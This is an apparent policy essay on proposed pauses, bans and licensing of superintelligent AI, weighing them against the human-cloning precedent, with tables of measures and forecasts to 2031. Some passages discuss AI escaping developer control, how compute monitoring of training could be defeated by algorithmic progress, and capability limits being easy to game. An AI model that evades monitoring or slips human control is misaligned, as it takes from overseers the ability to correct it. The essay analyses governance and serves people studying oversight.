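The pause in this bill is an odd sort of precaution because it would end when the department was ready, whether or not researchers had learned anything about safety by then. The October 2025 statement said what evidence would lift its prohibition, but under the bill no evidence would lift the ban by itself. A company that had found a way to control superintelligence would have to persuade Congress to repeal the law. Annas and colleagues had wanted their species treaty to work the same way.

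Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act early rather than wait for "another warning shot". If the first failure might leave no chance to recover, a rule that requires proof of harm comes too late. This is a good argument for some barrier before superintelligence, but it does not show that the barrier should be permanent.

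In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September, under a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. The bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation" of superintelligent systems. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. The government answered that the bill is not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Bills of this kind rarely become law without the government's help. The American bill is also unlikely to pass.

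### What the companies promised and what they now propose

The press release for the Sanders bill quotes the companies' own promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", in comparable circumstances. These were strong precautionary rules, since a company would have to stop unless it could satisfy itself that its safeguards were good enough.

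Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. This reason is only partly convincing, because if each company might make its own mistake, a pause by one still reduces the total danger. But Kaplan was surely right that pausing alone would put Anthropic at a large disadvantage. The episode also confirms that a promise a company can withdraw offers little protection once keeping it would hurt the company.

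In July more than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research, meaning research done by AI systems. The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, and their number later passed 1,300, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the ability to pause, including ways to check that a foreign laboratory has really slowed down, but not for a pause itself. This is much easier to sign, but it is also sensible, since a pause that nobody can verify rewards whoever cheats. In response, members of Congress introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a monitoring and disclosure bill that would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) track how far AI systems can carry out AI research.

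Anthropic's draft bill disappointed many who had trusted the company. *Politico* published a leaked copy in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

The following month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made stronger proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. It also proposes that a company that builds a much stronger model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but this wait would be a small moratorium on the step he thinks most dangerous. A company that made two such jumps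 a year would spend four to six months of it waiting, though it could still sell the new model and use older ones for research. The value of the wait depends on what the evaluators could learn in that time.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. This too is strong precaution, because a company that could not show adequate safeguards would have to stay below the limit. But Altman and Brockman would start with an agreement among the companies, and companies have a poor record of keeping promises.

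Limits also need a unit of measurement, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 10, a model is on average as unsure of the next word, or piece of a word, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A lower figure means better prediction. Kaplan replied on 4 December, in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. That could make a model far better at tasks such as breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting text. The objection is serious, although Kaplan also published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on the problem.

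| Measure | Kind | Who must prove what | If they cannot | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Moratorium | Developers, that effects will be positive | Training stops for at least six months | A request that no leading laboratory met |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Moratorium | Supporters of superintelligence, that it is safe and wanted | The prohibition stays | A request |
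| California's SB 1047 | Testing | The state, that a release is unreasonably risky | The model stays on sale | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | The state, that a company hid something or broke its own framework | No penalty | In force |
| EU duties for the largest models | Disclosure and testing | The company, that it has looked for risks and reduced them | Fines, or withdrawal of the model | In force |
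| EU rules for high-risk systems | Testing before sale | The supplier, that the system meets the requirements | No sale | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| US framework for early access | Testing in form, licensing in practice | The company, but nobody has published what | The government may press for a limited release | In operation, unpublished |
| Export-control order on two models | Temporary ban | Nobody publicly | Foreigners lose access | Models restored in July 2026 |
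| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure and testing | The Secretary, that the danger is imminent | The model stays in use | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Licensing | The company, that its model deserves approval | No release | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Testing, with power to block | The company, that its model meets government standards | The Secretary may block it | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban, moratorium and licensing | Nobody for superintelligence; the company for other advanced systems | No development or no deployment | Proposed |
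| Sobel's bill | Ban | Nobody | Not applicable | Proposed, without government support |
| Amodei's plan | Testing, power to block and short waits | The company at first, then the government | The government may block training | Proposed |
| OpenAI leaders' plan | Moratorium at each limit | The company, that its safeguards are adequate | It stays below the limit | Proposed |

The rules in force mostly ask for disclosure and testing. Licensing exists only in an American programme that officially isn't one.

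### Capture, rivals and definitions

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. On this view, the leading companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI was already advocating licences for powerful models in 2023, when it was well ahead of its competitors.

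The thresholds in the bills are a fairly good answer to the objection. If a verifier cost $10 million a year, which is only a guess, a company that had spent $10 billion on AI over three years would add 0.3% to that spending, and a start-up would not need a verifier. The objection is stronger against licensing, because officials may come to favour applicants they know.

Capture can also produce rules that are too weak, and the leaked Anthropic draft is better evidence of this kind of capture than of the kind Sacks described. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest companies would choose and pay the organisation that judges it, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds before 2008. To address this, the bill would require a yearly report to Congress on whether these verifiers were still independent. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act,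 would avoid that conflict of interest, but the government would need to hire enough people who understand the models.

The objection about rivals abroad is stronger. RANE warned that limits on release could help Chinese companies win in both building and selling competing models. Sanders and Casar answer by including international agreements and export controls in their bill, but neither would be in place when an American pause began. A short delay is easier to defend. If American companies lead by several months, they can wait 60 or 90 days without losing that lead, whereas a pause with no fixed end could use it up before countries negotiated an agreement. Whatever China does, the United States also still faces dangers at home, such as a model breaking into a hospital's computers.

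ITIF, a think tank that favours technological innovation, objected to the Sanders bill, arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF 2026). Supporters of a ban might answer that people would keep the AI they already have and lose only more capable future systems. Whether that is true depends on how the bill defines superintelligence.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That is much less than most people mean by the word, and such a system arguably exists already. Del Schlangen objected in Reason that the bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "precursor" trait. The first trait listed is the capacity to automate or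 greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors said when announcing the bill that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their own account, then, the bill would outlaw systems now in use. Its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

The sponsors could reply that they intend the definition to cover present models. If those models are already escaping their developers' control, a definition that excluded them would not serve the bill's purpose. But then ITIF's complaint applies in full, and the sponsors should openly acknowledge that the bill would take away tools that many people use.

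Casar has since suggested what he calls a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. The SAFE AI Act addresses the same danger without defining superintelligence. It would let CAISI require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or the computing power and other resources that go into them, and to keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this authority to forbid fully automated AI research. Officials can count chips and check whether a person approved an experiment, but measuring the growth of capabilities is much harder, and the companies' own scientists don't yet agree on how to do it.

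## Does the cloning precedent apply to advanced AI?

Opponents of a ban on superintelligence often say that nobody can stop a technology for long, and supporters answer that people have already stopped human cloning. Scientists have been able to clone human embryos since 2013, yet as far as anyone knows, no cloned child has been born.

### The argument from precedent

Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives the fullest version of this answer in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She wrote for people who feared that AI might kill everyone but thought it hopeless to try to slow it down, and she argued that restraint is ordinary. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year. Her list of valuable technologies that people have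 held back also includes nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering, and the cloning and genetic modification of human beings. She found the last two notable because countries had barely pursued them, "without explicit coordination", even though doing so might have given them an advantage.

Grace also thought that people overestimate economic pressure. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Coordination doesn't always require a treaty, either. For example, hardly anyone goes out in Victorian dress, simply because other people would find it odd.

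In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Anthony Aguirre (2024), a physicist who helps to run the Future of Life Institute, used the precedent to support an indefinite cap on the computation that anyone may use to train or run a neural network. He named human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and advanced biological weapons as technologies that humanity had chosen not to develop or had stopped advancing. Two of these are poor examples of restraint. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the name of eugenics before they gave it up, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after signing a treaty against them.

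The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected a much longer list. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he noted that states had abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never carried out. Maas has since gathered about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need checking. He thinks people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that states built better than the ones they didn't, and because they later assume that whatever a state gave up would never have worked.

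This warning is useful, but a list of abandoned projects is also bound to include many that were simply bad. For example, Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but the batteries of the time were also heavy and ran down quickly. He concedes that the motives are hard to separate.

### What the missing clones can show

The usual reply to Grace and Aguirre is that hardly anyone wanted to clone a person, so the absence of clones is weak evidence about whether people can resist a technology they do want. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* offers a good standard for judging this, as it covers cases in which somebody could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Cloning seems to fail the first part of that standard.

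The best-known cloning company, Clonaid, came out of a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity. In December 2002 it announced a cloned baby but never produced any evidence. No large company or government has put serious money into cloning children. *Ask LW*, an informal online discussion of why nobody clones children, mentions one prominent volunteer, the economist Bryan Caplan, who has written that he would like to raise his own clone.

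Even the scientific reason for getting better at cloning human embryos has weakened. Greely notes that researchers can now make stem cells by returning a patient's adult cells to an embryo-like state, an alternative to making them from cloned embryos. He doubts that people also lost interest because experts explained that a clone would not be an exact copy of anybody, though he would like to think so.

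The absence of clones is therefore weak evidence that the bans work. Suppose someone initially thinks the bans are equally likely to work or to make no difference. If they work, the chance of seeing no clone by now might be 95%. If they make no difference, it might still be 80%, because the procedure is dangerous and few people want it. Seeing no clone should then raise their confidence in the bans from 50% to only 54%. The 80% is a guess, but Greely's observation that many countries never banned cloning supports a high figure. Nobody is known to have cloned a child in those countries either, so something other than the law was probably enough to prevent it.

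Danger was part of the reason people held back from cloning humans, though perhaps not the only one. According to *The Scope and Nature of the Inquiry*, a 2020 study produced cloned macaques with no sign of developmental abnormality, and no rush to clone people followed.

Grace could accept all of this, because her main claim was that technology is not inevitable, and cloning supports that claim. But cloning provides almost no evidence that governments can hold back a technology that rich companies badly want to build, which is what someone who wants to ban superintelligence needs to show.

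AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines harder cases, drawing on Jeffrey Heninger's research into geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, yet climate scientists and campaigners have largely prevented even small experiments. Safety rules have made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but no company ran one in time.

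Social norms and regulation were clearly strong enough in these cases to hold back something of great value. But that value was spread across many people. A cooler planet would benefit everyone without making anyone in particular rich, and Pfizer would not have earned much more by selling its vaccine a month earlier. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show real resistance to temptation, and it expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily.

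Medicines are a better precedent in this respect. Drug companies can earn billions from their products, but they still spend years on trials because they may not sell without approval. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred Americans, and in response Congress passed a law the following year requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. However, this precedent supports licensing rather than a permanent ban.

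### Warnock as a model for AI

Mary Warnock's committee is a different kind of precedent, because it allowed embryo research up to a limit. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, recommends it as a model in her book *AI Needs You* (2024). According to the review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), she compares AI with the space race, IVF and the early internet, and finds IVF the most similar. People in the 1970s and 1980s also feared corporate influence and worried about what it would mean to be human. In her view, Britain answered those fears by setting boundaries carefully and seeking consensus.

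The review objects that fertility treatment has an unusually clear goal, giving a couple a child, so people could agree fairly easily on what lay beyond it. It also finds that her account depends heavily on the personal qualities of Warnock and Margaret Thatcher, which no government can deliberately reproduce.

The idea has supporters in Parliament. In January, Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative peer (not the Harding who wrote *AI Needs You*), asked the government to consider a similar inquiry (Hansard, *AI Systems*, 2026). She said that Britain's AI Security Institute studies what models do, but nobody has the job of deciding what they should do. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt cited her proposal when he asked for an international moratorium on superintelligence (Hansard, 2026). Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable but also supported her proposal. Lord Clement-Jones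 recalled that a Lords committee had recommended the Warnock approach eight years earlier. The minister answered that existing regulators would deal with most AI where people use it, and did not take up the suggestion.

A commission like Warnock's could help with questions that depend on shared values, such as whether a toy company should be allowed to sell small children an artificial friend. It would help less with superintelligence, because the main dispute there is whether anybody could control it, and a panel of lay people can't settle that by consulting public feeling.

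The limit would also be harder to set. An embryo reaches the same stage on its fourteenth day now as it did in 1984. The nearest equivalent for AI is a limit on the number of operations used in training, but developers keep making training more efficient, so a model at the limit in 2030 would be far more capable than one at the same limit today. Parliament would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability at the same level. And Britain could license every laboratory within its borders that worked on embryos, whereas, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes, most development of the leading AI systems takes place in the United States.

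### Four technologies compared

| | Reproductive cloning | Heritable genome editing | Enhancement drugs | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial demand | Almost none | Small but growing | Large | Enormous |
| Military value | None to speak of | Little, and a generation away | Some; air forces have given pilots stimulants | Very high |
| Capable actors | Probably dozens of laboratories | Probably hundreds of laboratories | Anyone who can get the pills | A handful of companies, with others close behind |
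| Cost | Perhaps millions for a first birth | Perhaps millions for a first birth | A few dollars a dose | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more for a leading model |
| Detecting a breach | Easy after birth if someone tests both child and donor | Hard unless someone already suspects it | Hard outside sport | Fairly easy for large training runs, hard for copies |
| Substitutes | Donor eggs and sperm, adoption | Embryo selection, for most couples | Coffee, sleep, practice | Existing AI, for many purposes |
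| Visible victims | Deformed animals, no people | Three children whose health nobody has verified | People who become dependent | Some from present systems, none from superintelligence |
| Agreement among scientists | Nearly complete that it is unsafe | Broad that it is too early | Mixed | Deeply divided |
| Did use come before the rule? | No | Once, in China | Yes | Yes for present systems, no for superintelligence |

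Advanced AI differs most from cloning in how much money is behind it. In 2025 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $300 billion on capital projects, much of it on data centres and the chips inside them. Maas identified several features that helped past restraint, including a single institution in charge and a long period of development with no profitable product along the way. AI had neither in 2022, and it has moved further from both since, because companies can sell each improvement and use the income to pay for the next.

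He also listed public aversion, and AI now faces more of it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In a poll the Future of Life Institute published that October, 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proved safe or should never exist. Both figures are well short of the 88% who called cloning wrong in 1997. Aversion to AI also differs in kind, because people who worry about superintelligence can still use chatbots, while almost nobody who condemned cloning was using it.

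Military value separates AI from the other three technologies almost as sharply. Cloning never required militaries to weigh a strategic advantage against the risk of losing control. Lord Hunt told the Lords that the major powers have a strong motive to use AI to gain a decisive advantage. He added that they could lose control of their own weapons and infrastructure, which gives them a reason to agree on limits.

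Advanced AI should be easier to govern than cloning mainly because fewer actors can build it. The leading models need tens of thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest patterns. In a 2025 survey of the world's large AI computing clusters, the research group Epoch AI found about three-quarters of the computing power it could trace in the United States and about 15% in China. Those two governments could therefore halt most of the work if both wanted to, which no two governments could have done for cloning.

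But even a small number of developers is too many if one mistake could be catastrophic. Suppose ten companies each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. The chance that at least one of them builds it is about 65%. AI Impacts points out that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a norm that prevents most plants from being built prevents most of the harm. An equally effective norm on AI would not be enough if a single AI system could threaten everyone.

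Aguirre thought people could get nearly all the benefits they want from AI without building anything superhuman. The limit he proposed, which he called a "Gate", was just beyond the best systems of early 2024, and companies have since gone well past it. Narrow systems are good substitutes for some purposes, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but not for a company that wants software to do the work of a whole department.

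Current AI systems have visible victims. Parents in the United States have sued AI companies over teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and women have found AI-generated nudes of themselves online. These cases have led to rules about particular products, but they do less to support a ban on superintelligence, because legislators can change how chatbots behave without stopping anyone from building a more capable model.

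Scientists were nearly unanimous that cloning a person would be dangerous, and a legislator who banned it could cite that agreement. On superintelligence, Lord Tarassenko contrasted Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who thinks it may be close, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is far off and that language models will not lead to it. A legislator who bans superintelligence therefore has to decide which scientists to believe.

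One difference from cloning favours restraint. The heads of some leading AI companies say they would slow down if everybody else did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said so at Davos in January 2026, and in June Anthropic wrote that slowing development would "likely be a good thing" if it were possible. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) objected that American unemployment was only 4.3%, despite forecasts that AI would eliminate jobs. That is a fair reply to the forecasts, but it doesn't address Anthropic's stated concern that people could lose control of AI. A better reason for doubt is that promising to slow down if everyone else does commits a company to nothing until somebody organises a joint slowdown.

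### Is AI easier to monitor than biology?

The history of weapons mostly supports Francis Fukuyama's claim to Fasting that governments can monitor large nuclear plants but not biotechnology. The Soviet Union's biological programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Nuclear inspection has failed too, as inspectors discovered Iraq's secret uranium enrichment programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. But a laboratory is still far easier to hide than an enrichment plant.

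He is less convincing about babies, which were the main subject of his 2002 book. Anyone who wants a cloned or edited child needs eggs, a woman willing to carry the pregnancy and a clinic to transfer the embryo. Governments can license and inspect clinics, as Britain does. Regulators may still miss a determined doctor. The world learned about the edited twins in China largely because He Jiankui entered the trial in a public register and wanted credit for it, and somebody who wanted secrecy would have been much harder to catch.

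Lord Markham's view of AI was the opposite of what Fukuyama's reasoning suggests. He told the Lords that nuclear weapons need "massive infrastructure" that other countries can observe, while superintelligent AI takes fewer resources and is much easier to hide, even for North Korea or al-Qaeda.

A rough calculation shows that Al-Qaeda could not secretly train a leading model today, because it could not get the chips or hide the building that housed them. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many companies used in 2024, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, needs 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work from one such chip, or 90 days from about 32,000 of them. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so the whole site needs about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as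 37,000 American homes. Newer chips use less power for the same work, but companies also train larger models.

An inspector who finds the building still does not know what the chips are doing. AI Impacts observes that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Computation leaves nothing comparable to the particles from uranium enrichment, which an inspector can collect on a piece of cloth. So the inspector would need access to the machines or to reliable records of their use.

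Several proposals try to solve this by controlling the chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a system in which governments would move every large cluster into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. People could keep using existing AI systems. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that a few dozen advanced factories produce the chips, so inspectors would have few places to watch. Chips already sold are harder to account for, and American prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling restricted ones to China.

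The time available for all this is limited. Suppose better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After four years, a model that once needed 32,000 chips would need about 400, drawing a little over half a megawatt, which a large office building might use. Lord Markham would then be right about that model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that such progress could defeat monitoring, so it would also restrict research into better algorithms. This is the most intrusive part of the plan and the hardest to enforce, because a few people with an idea can do the research. One of its precedents, the American rule that treated strong encryption as a weapon until 1996, is not encouraging, because programmers had spread encryption software around the world years before the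 rule ended.

For now, AI training is closer to nuclear fuel than to biotechnology, but it is becoming more like biotechnology. A finished model already resembles a genetic sequence, because anyone who has the file can copy it.

### Forecasts

If the comparison is right, how long a restriction on AI lasts should depend mainly on how much people lose by it and whether officials can detect violations. This leads to five forecasts, each running to the end of 2031.

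Narrow bans based on dignity will mostly survive, as long as they prohibit one specific act that few respectable businesses need. The European ban on nudification apps is the clearest example. When a large group comes to want what is forbidden, legislators will probably loosen the ban rather than repeal it. Devaney (2025), in *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, calls that rule's survival for more than three decades remarkable, and even the regulator that wants to change it has asked to extend the limit to 28 days, not abolish it. The ban on reading emotions at work is likely to gain exceptions in the same way. This forecast is wrong if the EU repeals one of these bans outright.

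Broad statements that AI must respect human dignity will keep appearing in treaties and preambles, but they will seldom decide anything by themselves. Governments that disagree about what dignity forbids can all sign them because the statements leave that question open. Evidence against this prediction would be a European or American court relying on dignity alone to block an AI product that consenting adults want, such as a chatbot that imitates a customer's dead mother.

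If an AI system causes a disaster that kills at least a hundred people, the United States or the EU will probably require companies, within two years, to get approval before releasing their most capable models. Without such a disaster, disclosure rules and informal pressure on companies will probably remain the norm. Approval requirements for medicines also followed disasters, and AI Impacts found that opponents of nuclear power and of challenge trials still cite particular disasters decades later. Once a licensing body exists, it is likely to become stricter than its founders intended, because the public blames regulators for what they approve and rarely for what they refuse.

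*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* distinguishes temporary halts that governments or scientists soon lifted, such as the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA and the 2014 pause on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, from those that became permanent bans. The essay calls an indefinite pause on AI somewhat plausible and warns that campaigners might cause one by accident. The record suggests the opposite danger, that a pause would end too soon. Scientists wanted to resume recombinant DNA and virus research, and they did. California's moratorium on cloning became permanent when almost nobody was waiting for it to end, but investors and a very large number of users would be waiting for an AI pause to end.

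A commentary from the National University of Singapore adds that Anthropic's proposal for a pause did not include criteria for ending it, and that without them "a pause is merely a deferral". A halt without such criteria is easy to lift early because nobody can point to an unmet condition. If a government does halt the training of large general-purpose models, it will probably lift or weaken the halt within two years, whether or not researchers have made the models safe. Rules that require a wait of two or three months before a particular step could stay in force much longer, because they cost companies less. A general halt that lasted three years against the companies' wishes would show that governments are better able to sustain one than predicted here.

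A permanent ban on superintelligence is the least likely of the five. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes the best case that states could agree to prohibit it, at least until scientists agree it is safe and the public consents. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he argues that no state has an interest in anyone building something nobody can control. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which gives its owner power, an uncontrollable machine would take power away from its owner too. This argument holds if leaders believe the machine would be uncontrollable, but a leader who thinks her own engineers could probably control it still has a strong reason to build it.

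An agreement would also have to look fair. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that some researchers draw the lesson that rivals will not accept a plan that locks in one country's lead. A ban that froze AI at its present level would leave American companies ahead, so China would want something in return.

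If the US and Chinese governments were both badly frightened by advanced AI, they might well agree to stop developing it. Rather than a permanent ban, they would probably choose a long moratorium that experts could end, because it is easier to sign and could still allow the benefits later. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes a moratorium that would end when people had "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. This forecast would be wrong if either country enacted a ban with no condition for ending it and enforced it against one of its own leading companies.
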